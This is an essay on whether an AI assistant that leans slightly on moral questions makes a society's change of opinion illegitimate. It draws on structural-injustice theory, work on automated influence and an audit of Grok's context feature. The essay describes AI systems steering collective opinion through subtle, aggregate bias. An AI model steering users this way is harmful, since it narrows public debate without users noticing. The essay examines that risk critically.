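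It is hard to say which side of that line moral questions fall on. Zollman's effect appears when results are scarce and slow to arrive, and nobody runs trials of whether eating meat is wrong. But the absence of trials may also mean that the model doesn't apply at all. The closest thing to testing a moral view is probably to live by it, defend it and work out its best version. If most people who defend eating meat gave up that view early on, nobody might ever develop, say, a good account of what small farms with decent conditions would justify. Future assistants would also have less to report on that side, since they learn from what people write.

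A single assistant also resembles the connected group of doctors. When everyone hears the same considerations in the same year, an early misjudgment about which of them matter reaches the whole country at once. This could happen even with the perfectly balanced assistant, because it can balance only the arguments people have already made.

None of this shows that the change of view was illegitimate. The unlucky doctors were mistaken about the treatment, but nobody wronged them. The independence thesis does, however, undermine the claim that the society must have learned something because each of its members reasoned well. It may have, or it may have stopped investigating too early, and we can't tell which from the conversations alone.

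### What is left of the principle

Part of the just-steps principle still holds. Anyone who calls a country's new opinion illegitimate has to find something wrong with how people reached it. It isn't enough that the opinion is new or lopsided, or that an AI helped bring it about.

Fair persuasion leads to a result that nobody can complain about, but only as long as the circumstances that made it fair still hold at each step. A follower of Nozick could reply that this condition adds nothing to the original principle. On this view, if Ana's daughter had no way to weigh what the assistant told her, her conversation was not a fair step, so the principle never covered it.

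That reply is correct, but it greatly weakens the case for interaction-level tests. The principle was attractive because it seemed to let us judge a country by checking its conversations. If a step is fair only in decent circumstances, nobody can tell whether a conversation was fair without knowing the circumstances in which it took place.

The defender could still insist that accurate, balanced reasons make a conversation fair wherever it takes place. *The Limits of Background Justice* describes the same choice for property. Rawls may be holding his opponents to values of freedom and fairness that they already accept, or he may be claiming that their idea of freedom and fairness was too limited from the start. The paper takes him to mean the latter, which leaves a convinced libertarian free to dismiss the criticism. The first kind of criticism has a better chance when applied to influence.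 People who care about fair persuasion already care that the listener can weigh what she hears, since that is most of what separates persuading her from manipulating her. It would be odd for them to care about that ability but not about whether she has anything to weigh the answer against.

Someone can accept the condition without supporting state supervision of opinion. *The Later Rawls's Critique of Libertarianism*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, agrees that Nozick neglected the shared rules a society needs, but argues that such rules can emerge without a state to impose them, and that courts, priests and friends are among those who could settle disputes. Rival assistants, churches and relatives might likewise keep a debate going without any official in charge. Rawls would answer that nothing guarantees that they will, and the newspaper that closed after ten years is the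 sort of case he had in mind.

Ben has no complaint on any of these views, since he changed his mind while people were still around to contradict him. Ana's daughter may have one, but it is hard to say against whom, because the assistant answered her well and the subscribers who left the newspaper had a right to leave. Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice deals with cases like hers.

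## What do structural accounts say is wrong when nobody has done wrong?

Young, an American political theorist, explained her theory through an invented woman, Sandy, in her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). Sandy is a single mother of two who has to move because a developer has bought the run-down city building where she rents a flat and plans to turn it into condominiums. She spends more than three hours a day on buses to and from her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall, so she hopes to find somewhere closer. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few flats near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a down payment for a car so that she can live further out. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, then learns that the landlord wants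 three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords there usually do. She can't pay it and may end up homeless.

Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly. Young thinks that Sandy isn't to blame either, because she works steadily and keeps to the rules. Young also thinks that Sandy hasn't simply been unlucky, since anyone who knows how housing markets work could predict that some people in a city like hers won't find a decent home they can afford. The shortage comes from what thousands of renters, buyers, lenders, planners and builders do for ordinary reasons. For example, young professionals want to live near the centre, which makes it profitable to convert buildings like Sandy's. Most of these people don't intend the result, and many regret it.

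Young calls this *structural injustice*. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she says it exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups of people with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while letting others dominate or giving them a wide range of opportunities. Sandy's own choices hardly affect this judgement. Barry and Ferracioli explain in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a critical review of the book, that Young grants Sandy might have gained more qualifications before she had children, but cares about whether anybody should be in such a vulnerable position.

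Ana's daughter ended up in her situation in much the same way, through other people's reasonable decisions to cancel a newspaper and stop arguing with friends. It is less clear whether her situation is unjust by Young's definition, because Sandy may lose her home, while Ana's daughter has a patient and well-informed adviser. Still, people probably learn to judge moral arguments by taking part in them, so one could say her whole generation lacks the means to develop that ability.

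Young's definition also requires that others benefit from the process. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) likewise finds Sandy's insecurity especially unjust because other people in her affluent society benefit from the practices that caused it. In the meat example the company benefits, because each newspaper that closes leaves more people with nowhere else to ask. If nobody benefited, the country might still be worse off, but her definition would give us no reason to call that unjust.

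### Responsibility without blame

When something goes wrong, we usually look for whoever caused it and ask whether they acted voluntarily and knew what they were doing. Young calls this the *liability model* and thinks courts and everyday morality both need it. Some landlords discriminate or let their buildings decay, and they deserve blame. But the housing shortage would remain without them, and nobody could trace Sandy's share of it to a particular buyer or planner.

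Young proposes a *social connection model* for such cases. People are responsible for a structural injustice if their actions contribute to the processes that produce it, even if nobody can blame them for it. Finding one person responsible doesn't clear anyone else. A court would ask whether Sandy's landlord departed from accepted practice, whereas Young asks whether the practice itself is acceptable. The responsibility is also forward-looking. People meet it by joining with others to change the process, and they have a good deal of freedom in how they do so. Those who suffer the injustice share the responsibility, and Young thinks they should sometimes take the lead, because they have the most at stake and a good idea of how a proposed remedy would affect them.

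This seems to make nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything, as Young acknowledges. She answers that people's shares of responsibility differ. In the book she suggests considering how much power people have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how well they can act together. By these tests the company that runs the meat assistant has the largest share. The subscribers who left the newspaper and Ana's daughter, who could start a debating club, have small ones.

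Barry and Ferracioli think the liability model can do more than Young supposes. Suppose that Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the two fires join. Both women are liable, although either fire alone would have destroyed the house. It would be strange to bill the newspaper's former subscribers on the same basis. But Barry and Ferracioli would hold people liable for an unjust arrangement only if they help to sustain it, can find out about reforms that would improve it, and wouldn't have to give up much. A subscriber who cancelled and then voted against a cheap scheme to keep local papers alive might be liable.

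They also object that a model concerned mainly with the future lets people off too lightly. Suppose people in rich countries do nothing about sweatshops for twenty years. If Young doesn't blame them for that inaction, they have little reason to act now, but if she does, her view is much closer to the liability model than she admits. Gentile (2024), in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, reports a similar objection from Robert Goodin and Barry, who add that Young's reasons for not holding people responsible for the past would also apply to the future.

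Influence is illegitimate only if someone has a justified complaint about it. The model identifies who should help Ana's daughter, but people also ought to help the victims of a flood, which wrongs nobody, so a duty to help doesn't show that anyone has such a complaint.

### Three objections to automated influence

Benn and Lazar trace the complaint to the power that such processes create. Writing before chat assistants were in wide use, they discuss *automated influence*, which is the use of AI to collect and analyse data about people and then target them with content intended to shape their behaviour. They argue that three common objections to it are each stronger as a criticism of the whole arrangement than as a complaint on behalf of one user.

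The most familiar objection is about privacy. Suppose a company infers from a man's music, podcasts and browsing that he is gay. He may feel that the company had no right to use his data like that. Benn and Lazar doubt that this complaint is very strong. The record of what he listened to is also a record of the company's service, so he isn't the only one with a claim to it. They also don't think it is wrong in itself to draw a sound conclusion from facts one properly knows, although acting on it may be wrong.

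The man could also have refused to share his data, but refusing may achieve very little. A company can train its model on a sample, perhaps as small as a fifth of its users, and then apply it to everybody else using the little that they can't avoid revealing, such as their type of device and internet address. Once enough users have agreed, the others gain almost nothing by refusing, and their only real alternative is to give up the internet. Benn and Lazar argue that consent doesn't license a practice when people have no reasonable alternative. As with the newspaper, people who did nothing wrong have together removed an option that others would have liked to keep.

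The structural version of the objection is that the whole business encourages constant recording. Companies that earn money from behavioural data have a reason to record everything, and people fill their homes with smart speakers, televisions and doorbells that do the recording. Benn and Lazar think that everyone has a claim to some space where nobody can observe them, and that this claim resembles our authority over our own bodies. It would be wrong to cut off a little of someone's hair while he slept, even for a good cause and even if he never found out. Constant recording also makes society less free, because the state can get at the recordings, and less equal, because a few people can watch everyone else. They cite "God View", a display of the location of everyone using an Uber, which the company's founder used to switch on as a party trick.

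*Exploitation*, as Benn and Lazar define it, is intentionally taking advantage of having more knowledge, power or resources than someone else to get terms they would never accept on an equal footing. An art collector does this if he buys a masterpiece for almost nothing from an owner who has no idea what it is. But one user's data are worth almost nothing. A better comparison, they suggest, is a priceless jigsaw with many copies of every piece, scattered among millions of people. The collector buys a full set without telling anyone what the set is worth, then spends a lot of money and ingenuity on assembling it. Free use of a search engine doesn't seem an unfair price for one piece.

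The bargain looks worse if we treat users as a single party. Together they supply something enormously valuable, but the companies keep most of the resulting money and knowledge and decide what to do with both. Benn and Lazar mention the Covid pandemic, when executives at Apple and Google, rather than elected officials, decided how to weigh privacy against public health in the use of phone data. Users could demand better terms if they bargained together, but personalised services show them different things, and companies encourage them to see every problem as a matter of individual choice.

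Benn and Lazar don't think manipulation has to be hidden. It is enough that someone undermines a person's ability to choose in line with his own goals, for instance by playing on his biases or passing moods. Some targeted advertising does this, but it seldom works on any particular person and usually affects something like which product he buys, so in most cases his complaint is slight. Benn and Lazar make an exception for people whose whole picture of the world has changed because of what an algorithm kept showing them.

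Benn and Lazar's structural version is *stochastic manipulation*, in which an influence has only a small chance of changing what any one person does but noticeably changes what a large group does. They argue that the low odds weaken the complaint even of the people it works on. Suppose an advertiser tries a trick on 25 people, with a 1 in 25 chance of success each time, and it works only on Carl. Trying to manipulate someone and failing isn't much better than trying at the same odds and succeeding. So if the advertiser wronged Carl as badly as he would have with a trick that was almost bound to work, he wronged the other 24 nearly as badly too, which is hard to believe. Carl's complaint must therefore be weaker than that of someone who had almost no chance of resisting. Benn and Lazar accept that the damage to Carl's own choice is the same whatever the odds were, but they think the advertiser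 showed him less disrespect because the odds were low.

Benn and Lazar think the serious harm is to the public. This kind of influence gives a few people great power, and it also gives everyone else reason to distrust their fellow citizens. Benn and Lazar compare this to suspecting that some of one's neighbours are Cylons, robots that look exactly like people and that a central controller can reprogramme at any time. Even if there were hardly any Cylons, the suspicion would make it hard to debate with anyone in good faith. The problem is worse because the companies know how well their influence works while the public has to guess.

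Benn and Lazar end with what they call a crisis of legitimacy. The new forms of power grew out of private business, so their only claim to legitimacy is that the people subject to them agreed. But people agreed one at a time, often with no reasonable alternative and no view of the whole, so their agreement does little to justify the combined result. The obvious remedy is an authority that could hold all the companies to common standards, but there is no good candidate. The companies could set and enforce the rules themselves, but they already have too much power. To repair public debate, for instance, they would have to promote what is good for people to know, whether people want it or not. Governments with full access to everybody's digital life would be even more dangerous, and their authority stops at the border. Benn and Lazar leave the problem unsolved and ask philosophers and citizens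 to find new ways for people to govern themselves online.

### From advertisements to an assistant

The meat assistant doesn't target Ana. It gives a farmer and a vegetarian the same extra argument and needs no data about Ana, so the privacy objection is weak here. But a company that stores forty of her conversations about right and wrong may know her better than one that knows what she buys.

The exploitation objection fits better. Ana's questions are worth almost nothing on their own, but the questions and objections of 100 million people show which arguments about meat persuade whom, and only the company can read them all. Journalists who suspect the assistant leans one way have to send it a long series of questions, while the company has ten years of replies on file. Together, users have given the company knowledge about how people in their country make up their minds, which the users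 themselves can't see.

If stochastic manipulation gives 100 million users the same small push and 800,000 change sides, each user has less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so. If Benn and Lazar are right about Carl, even the 800,000 have only a weak complaint. Their votes could still decide a referendum on factory farming.

Manipulation normally needs a manipulator. If the company never chose the assistant's lean and doesn't know about it, nobody is using the assistant to get their way. Benn and Lazar could still criticise the arrangement, because on their definition a social structure can be an unintended product of what people do. But their easiest criticism would be that the company could choose a lean tomorrow, on meat or on an election, and people outside might not find out for years.

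That objection also applies to a perfectly balanced assistant that everyone uses, so it explains why someone might worry about a country with one assistant before anybody has measured anything. But it also means the complaint is about the company's power rather than the country's change of mind, since that power would be equally objectionable if nobody's view of meat had changed.

### Why careful people are not enough

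Perhaps users could solve the problem by being more careful about what they believe. The philosopher Miranda Fricker proposed a similar remedy for a related fault, *testimonial injustice*, in which listeners believe a speaker less than they should because of prejudice, for instance about her accent, sex or skin colour. *There's No Justice* (2016), an article that disputes the remedy, quotes Fricker's view that epistemic justice (fairness in matters of knowledge) is a virtue we "can, and should, aim for in practice". Listeners with this virtue notice their prejudices and correct for them.

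Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, argues that institutions, as well as individuals, need the virtue of epistemic justice. In the University of Bristol's conference programme *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker credits Anderson with extending testimonial injustice from a fault in dealings between people to a fault in structures. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* makes a similar case about police, juries and complaints panels, arguing that citizens who can't get a fair hearing from them can't contest wrongful treatment and so lack political freedom.

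A society can form its beliefs badly even when its members listen well. Suppose Ana gives more weight to writers who are clear and cite their sources, a sensible habit that has nothing to do with prejudice. If farmers' children have mostly gone to bad schools, what farmers know about animals will reach her in worse prose or not at all, and she will discount what does reach her without doing anything wrong. Better schools would help, but more open-mindedness on her part would help only a little, because she can't consider what farmers never wrote. Even a perfectly balanced AI assistant would have the same gap, because farmers barely appear in the published debate it represents.

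Users' own precautions can fail for a similar reason. In a country where nearly everyone privately asks the same assistant, people might sensibly check each answer against a second source. But another company's assistant may well lean the same way, and an article may have been edited by an assistant.

Anderson doesn't conclude that a society can be unjust when everyone has behaved perfectly. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, quotes an earlier paper of hers: "Once everyone has done everything justice requires of them, the world is just." The two claims are compatible if justice requires people to build good institutions as well as to listen fairly. In that case somebody is at fault, probably as a voter or a minister of education, for what Ana never hears from farmers.

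### Is there a separate kind of wrong?

David Estlund asks how anything can be wrong when there are no culprits. He assumes that people can properly resent a wrong but only regret a misfortune, so asking whether resentment is proper is close to asking whether someone has a justified complaint. He points out that a hurricane could in principle produce the same social conditions as a housing market. If a storm destroyed all the cheap flats in the city, a woman might end up in exactly Sandy's situation, but it would be a mistake for her to resent the storm. So the structure alone can't justify Sandy's resentment, and the justification must have something to do with how her situation came about.

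The same test applies to Ana's daughter. If a flood destroyed every newspaper office and library in the country but spared the assistant's servers, she would be just as poorly placed to judge what she hears, and nobody would have wronged her. So if she has a complaint in the original story, it must be because people brought about her situation, and we must again ask which people did so and what they should have done instead.

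One response is that the position of Ana's daughter is bad but not wrong. Jonathan Wolff, for instance, regards structural harm in itself as merely unfortunate. This may well be right about her, and her position would still be a reason to subsidise newspapers. But anyone who accepts this response gives up the claim that the country's change of view was illegitimate.

Estlund thinks that theorists of structural injustice usually stop looking for culprits too early. People can be at fault for what they failed to do, for carelessness, and for old wrongs that still have effects, as when a builder ignores the safety code and dies long before his building collapses. Young clears Sandy's landlord and agent of wrongdoing, but she says much less about legislators and lobbyists. Barry and Ferracioli make the same criticism, pointing out that politicians decided how much to spend on social housing and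 whether investors could leave flats empty. In the meat example, a minister may have ignored warnings that the last newspapers were failing, and someone at the company may have decided that testing for leans was too expensive. The developer's share of the blame depends on what it could foresee and control.

This approach probably covers more cases than Young allowed, but it may not cover all of them. In the published version of his paper, Estlund describes a patient who will die unless one doctor cuts him open and another closes the wound. Neither is willing, and each can say that doing his part was pointless because the other wouldn't do his. The newspaper's subscribers have a similar excuse, since almost none of them could have saved it by staying. But the doctors were unwilling for a disgraceful reason, because the patient was black and both were racists, while the subscribers left only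 because they had found something quicker.

Collins, in *Rage Against the Machine*, replies that people can reasonably resent the structure itself. A tenant, for example, can be angry at the housing market without accusing any landlord. Collins thinks Estlund is wrong to treat a social structure as a state of affairs that can be separated from its causes. In her view, a structure is an object made up of people in roles, such as landlord and tenant, much as a machine is made up of parts, and it survives when one landlord replaces another. Philosophers have suggested that blame serves, among other things, to bring people's moral understanding closer together and to register protest. Collins argues that anger at a structure can do both, as long as the people who hear it can respond.

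This is a good account of what protest can achieve. Collins insists that anger is justified only when it serves the specific purpose of blame, not whenever it is useful, but in practice the two may be hard to tell apart. Estlund could still say that a protest against the way a country forms its opinions might do a lot of good even if that process has wronged nobody.

Structural injustice might also be reduced to unjust power. Maeve McKeown argues that a theory of structural injustice has to include power. She distinguishes pure cases, such as climate change, from avoidable ones, such as homelessness, and deliberate ones, such as sweatshop conditions. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, agrees with her general approach but finds it unclear what makes the result an injustice. Benn and Lazar's argument also fits this reduction, because they worry mainly that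 a few companies can do so much to everyone else without being accountable for it.

But the country's opinions could drift without any powerful company. Suppose it has 200 small assistants, none with more than 1 per cent of the users, and all of them give the case against meat an extra argument because they learned from much the same texts. The average view would move as far as it did with one assistant, and people would be just as unlikely to hear the other side. No company would have much power, and if one closed, its users would move to another with the same lean. Anyone who still objects to this process can't blame concentrated power. Young's theory looks more promising because it allows for many contributors and no culprit, but it requires that some people benefit at others' expense. Here it is hard to say who benefits, except perhaps the people whose side the assistants favour. Someone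 who sees nothing wrong with the 200 assistants probably objected to the single assistant only because of its company's power.

### Schools, churches and newspapers

Critics can also object that structural accounts condemn too much. Compulsory schooling may teach a whole country the same version of its history. A village priest can give one side of every moral question each Sunday for forty years. Plenty of towns had only one newspaper long before chat assistants existed. All of these have gradually influenced people's moral views, often without people noticing. The term "structural injustice" is already broad. Jugov (2025), in *What is Structural Injustice?*, lists examples that include global labour exploitation, structural racism, sexism and private market exchanges. Nuti, in *Towards a Pluralistic Account of Structural Injustice*, warns that it could become an umbrella term that hides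 the differences between these injustices and between the remedies they need.

Benn and Lazar's objections help separate the cases. Everyone knows which side the priest is on, and people who disagree can say so in the next village. A newspaper prints the same page for all its readers, so a rival can quote and answer it. Parents can read the school syllabus and, in a democracy, vote against the government that approved it. But the assistant replies to people in private, and only the company can see all the replies together. Judging by these differences would still mean condemning some churches and schools, such as a state church that runs every school and punishes dissent, but few people would count that against the standard.

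History makes the objection harder to answer. For centuries most people in Europe formed their moral views in places with one church and no newspaper. If such conditions make influence illegitimate, then many views people hold today, including some of the best ones, descend from illegitimate influence, and it is unclear why we should single out assistants. One answer is that legitimacy comes in degrees, so we should ask whether assistants make conditions better or worse than those they replace. This will vary from place to place. For someone in a village with one church, an assistant that gives four arguments on one side and three on the other would be a great improvement.

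Benn and Lazar would leave it to each society to decide how much concentration is too much, and a society could reasonably treat its schools and its assistants differently. But people who have asked an assistant about almost everything for ten years will probably also ask it whether it has too much influence, so their decision would depend partly on the process they were judging. The company can change how its assistant answers at any time, without waiting for that decision.

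## Could the model's general way of answering be the right thing to judge?

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed a notice to about 60 million American adults who logged in. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a guide to polling places and offered a button marked "I Voted", along with the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Robert Bond and colleagues, 2012) compared these users with about 600,000 who saw the notice without the faces and about 600,000 who saw no notice, using public voting records for some of them. People who had seen their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than people who had seen no notice, while the notice without faces made no measurable difference. The researchers estimated that the notice added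 about 340,000 votes in total, including those of friends it had reached only indirectly.

Few people would object to the notice itself, which was polite and easy to ignore and favoured no party. A strict rater might object to the social pressure from the faces, but neighbours put the same pressure on each other at every election.

In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (2014), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagined a close election in which Facebook's founder prefers one candidate. The company predicts its users' politics from the pages they have liked and shows the voting notice only to people who will probably vote the founder's way. If each candidate has 10 million supporters on the site, and the notice raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points among those who see it, showing it to everyone gives each candidate 39,000 more votes and leaves the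 margin unchanged. Showing it only to one candidate's supporters moves the margin 39,000 votes in her favor. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

A rater who read all 10 million notices would pass every one. She would find the fault only if she knew who received them and how those people were likely to vote. Users who got a reminder have nothing to complain about. Those who didn't get one lost very little, but they can object that the company withheld it because of their politics. Bus passengers could make the same objection if the driver announced the stops only to supporters of his own party.

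Political parties also remind only their own supporters to vote, and people generally accept this. But a party is open about which side it is on, and its rivals can canvass the people it skips. Facebook would be doing a party's work while appearing to offer a public service, and no rival could reach the other 10 million people in the same way. Whether it is wrong to choose who gets a harmless message therefore depends on who is choosing and whether others can see the choice and respond.

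The meat assistant treats all its users alike, but its bias also can't be seen in any single message, though it is obvious across all of them. That suggests judging the model's policy, meaning its general way of answering. A policy can be at fault because it treats people differently, as in Zittrain's example, or because it gives everyone the same slightly biased answer.

### Harmless pushes from a single source

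A defender of the lean can say that one extra argument makes almost no difference to anybody. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that defences of this kind rest on a mistake in moral arithmetic. In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and every day each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet every torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

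Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and thought they were still acting wrongly. In his view, an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, at least if the person acting knows about the others. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), doubts that every act in such a set could be harmless. He argues that if a thousand turns take someone from mild discomfort to severe pain, at least one turn must make a difference the victim could notice, and each torturer risks making that turn. This may or may not be true of pain, but it fits the meat example, where one small push changes the minds of about 800,000 people who were almost undecided.

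The reorganisation makes the case puzzling because it divides responsibility for each victim's pain among a thousand torturers. When one company's model makes all the pushes, responsibility isn't divided. The company is like a torturer before the reorganisation, who made every turn himself and couldn't excuse the result by pointing out how little each turn did. So we can hold the company responsible for the total effect without relying on Parfit's disputed claim about groups. The company can also correct the lean with one decision, without having to persuade a thousand people to stop together.

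However, the old-style torturer's turns all fell on one person, whereas the company's pushes fall on 100 million. We wouldn't call a man a torturer if he gave a million strangers one unnoticeable twinge each. Ana, with her forty conversations, is closer to Parfit's victim than Ben is. For most users, the pushes combine only in something the whole country shares, such as the result of a referendum on factory farming. Unlike severe pain, which is bad whatever causes it, a change in a country's opinion may be good or bad. Parfit's example helps to show who is responsible for the total effect, but a critic still has to find something wrong with the policy.

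### Writing a policy down

Anthropic already thinks about some replies in this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in training. Its discussion of risky requests includes an exercise of imagining 1,000 people who send the same message. One example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A few of the 1,000 might mean harm, but most would be curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Claude should refuse some other requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help.

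The exercise suits such requests because the senders differ in what they will do with the reply. It is less useful for the question about meat, where hardly anyone would misuse the answer and the problem is that the replies are all alike. If a model gives 1,000 people the single answer it judges best, and that answer is slightly biased, all 1,000 replies will be biased in the same direction.

Finding a lean requires comparing many replies, and 1,000 would usually be enough to reveal even a lean of 55 to 45. But a model can't make this comparison while answering Ana, because it sees only her conversation.

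Askell and colleagues discuss influence on opinion separately, under honesty. They warn that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. They want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to favour approaches that don't make everyone's opinions alike. A person who pressed his opinions on his friends would usually do nothing wrong, so they hold Claude to a stricter standard because of the number of people it reaches.

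The warning concerns Claude's own views, but the meat assistant's lean might not match any view it would state if asked. Companies that build products on Claude can also turn off some of its defaults. For example, an app for debate practice can have it argue only one side. The policy users encounter therefore depends partly on the app.

OpenAI's rule against steering users with an agenda counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering. The rule clearly covers a slant the company chose. It is less clear whether it covers one that arose by accident in training and that nobody noticed, because it would be strange to call that an agenda.

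Written rules also don't guarantee that the model follows them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), one purpose of publishing the constitution is to let people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. A journalist who found a lean in the model's answers could then criticise it by the company's own standard. Anthropic also looks for patterns itself. *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used four scales to measure the values Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations. One scale, for instance, might run from emotional warmth to rigour. The researchers compared the results across the company's models and across languages.

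Each of those models had slightly different training. Over ten years, the meat assistant would also go through many versions, and its lean might appear in one version but not the next, or only in Spanish. Its policy would therefore need to be judged again regularly.

### Tracing a lean to one instruction

Outsiders can sometimes judge a policy without seeing private conversations. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to give readers context. They gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, five times each, with the instructions that X had published. Grok made three short claims each time, 1,170 in total. The researchers then used another model, GPT-5.4, to classify each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

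When the post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of the claims supported it and 10 per cent opposed it, compared with more than half and only 4 per cent when the post was pro-life. The researchers define *support bias* as the chance that a claim supports a pro-life post minus the chance that a claim supports a pro-choice one. They estimated it at 24 percentage points (95 per cent interval, 9 to 38). Grok was also slightly more likely to contradict pro-choice posts than pro-life ones, by about 4 points.

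To find the cause, the researchers then tested Grok with parts of X's instructions removed. The instructions included four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers left out each in turn. One was to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who disapproves). Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by about 20 points. Without it, the researchers found no significant bias in either direction.

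A reader who pressed the button once would have seen three sentences of context and had no reason to suspect a pattern. The sentences might all have been accurate, since the audit measured which side they favoured, not whether they were true. People at X may not have intended a lean on abortion, because the quoted words don't mention it. But the lean has an identifiable cause in the quoted line, which somebody can delete.

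Comparing support for the two sides also partly avoids a problem with the meat example, where a rater has to decide how much room each side deserves before she can call an answer unbalanced. It doesn't avoid the problem completely, because the pro-life posts in the sample might have contained more claims that the evidence supports. But the posts and the facts about abortion stayed the same when the researchers removed the guideline. If the balance of the claims depends so heavily on a general instruction to challenge the mainstream, the merits of the posts can't be the whole explanation. Someone could still argue that the instruction corrects for sources that favour the pro-choice side, but then one would expect a pro-choice bias without it.

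The audit covers one topic, and its posts come from a collection researchers assembled for a 2016 competition. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the published instructions through the developer's programming interface, so the feature on the site may behave somewhat differently. They could trace the lean to one line only because X had published its instructions. Outsiders might measure a lean in the meat assistant and never find out what caused it.

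### When everyone meets the same quirk

Most teachers and newspaper columnists lean one way on eating meat, and we put up with them. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), a paper about automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman give a reason to object more when a model's general way of answering leans one way.

Some employers reject applicants for arbitrary reasons, such as the typeface of a CV. Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the applicant, who can try elsewhere. But if many employers use the same software, the same quirk may shut a person out of all of them. Suppose 20 employers each reject a tenth of good applicants for some arbitrary reason. If the reasons are unrelated, almost nobody is rejected by all 20 that way, but if all 20 use software with the same quirk, one good applicant in ten is.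 Each employer is as arbitrary as before, and the software may still pass the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups.

For the same reason, a columnist's lean is tolerable, while a universal assistant's may not be. Someone who reads several columnists will probably encounter leans in different directions, and can turn to another columnist if one seems unfair. If everybody asks one assistant, its lean affects the whole country, and there may be nobody else to ask.

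But unlike the rejected applicant, who goes without a job, Ana still gets a good answer. The closest parallel to the applicant is probably a farmer with a sensible argument about small farms. Some editors used to print it and others rejected it, but the assistant never mentions it to anyone. His complaint resembles the applicant's, but it isn't about how his own views changed, so it doesn't show that the influence on Ana was illegitimate. Ana has a related complaint if the argument would have mattered to her and she had no other way of hearing it.

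Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such systems so that the same people don't always lose. An assistant could likewise toss a coin to decide which side gets the extra argument. The pushes would then almost cancel out across the country, and over forty conversations most of them would cancel out for Ana too. This remedy is easy, and it shows that the objection is to the pattern, because any particular reply could be the same as before. But it makes sense only when the arguments are roughly equal, which they aren't on a question like whether slavery was wrong.

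### What a developer has to answer for

Young's theory suits people like the newspaper's former subscribers, who contributed to a bad result that none of them controlled. The company, by contrast, can change every future reply by removing the lean. It can also find out what its policy is, and it profits from the policy, so the usual grounds for blame apply much more easily to it than to the subscribers. Askell and colleagues accept part of this when they write that Anthropic is "ultimately responsible for Claude" and can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal.

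Whether a company deserves blame for a lean it didn't choose depends on what it could have known. It might reasonably have missed the lean in the first week, but after a year with 100 million users, it should have checked. Asking the model 1,000 contested questions 1,000 times each would produce a million replies. At an average of 500 words per reply and $15 per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), they would cost about $10,000. Rating the replies would add to the cost, but a company of that size could easily afford it. Once journalists have published evidence of the lean, a company that does nothing is choosing to keep it.

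The company should be able to explain why its model gives each side the room it does, and the explanation should refer to the arguments. The duty isn't simply to make every answer symmetrical, since some questions have much better arguments on one side. "Our experts think these four considerations matter most" is the right kind of explanation, even if the experts are wrong, while "Users in our tests clicked on that version more often" and "We don't know" are not.

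Zittrain favoured a different duty, drawn from the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of *information fiduciaries*, companies that would owe their users loyalty as doctors and lawyers do. This would rule out his example of a partisan voting notice, since a loyal company wouldn't withhold a reminder from a user because of their politics. It does less about a lean that is the same for everyone. Each user of the meat assistant gets a helpful answer, and loyalty to each user doesn't require the company to consider the combined effect of its answers.

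EU law seems to leave much of this to the companies. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they test them, but doesn't clearly require them to test for leans like the ones in the study. The Act's stricter rules on political influence cover systems intended to influence elections or voting, so a lean that nobody intended falls outside them, as it falls outside definitions of manipulation that require a manipulator. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to public debate and give approved researchers access to data, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think this falls short too.

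### What the policy leaves out

One objection is that the same policy can be acceptable in one place and objectionable in another. If the meat assistant had 100 users, its lean would matter no more than a teacher's. Its lean matters more in the country where nearly everyone asks it in private than in the one where people also hear opposing views from rival assistants and farmers' groups. According to this objection, if scale and opposing views make the difference, we are really judging the society around the policy.

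A defender can reply that we judge driving in the same way. Fifty miles an hour is reasonable on an empty road and reckless outside a school. Whether the speed is reasonable depends on the road, but we still blame the driver, because he should adjust his speed to it. Likewise, a company with most of a country's users should take more care than one with a hundred users. I think this reply works whenever a company can fix the problem by changing its own policy.

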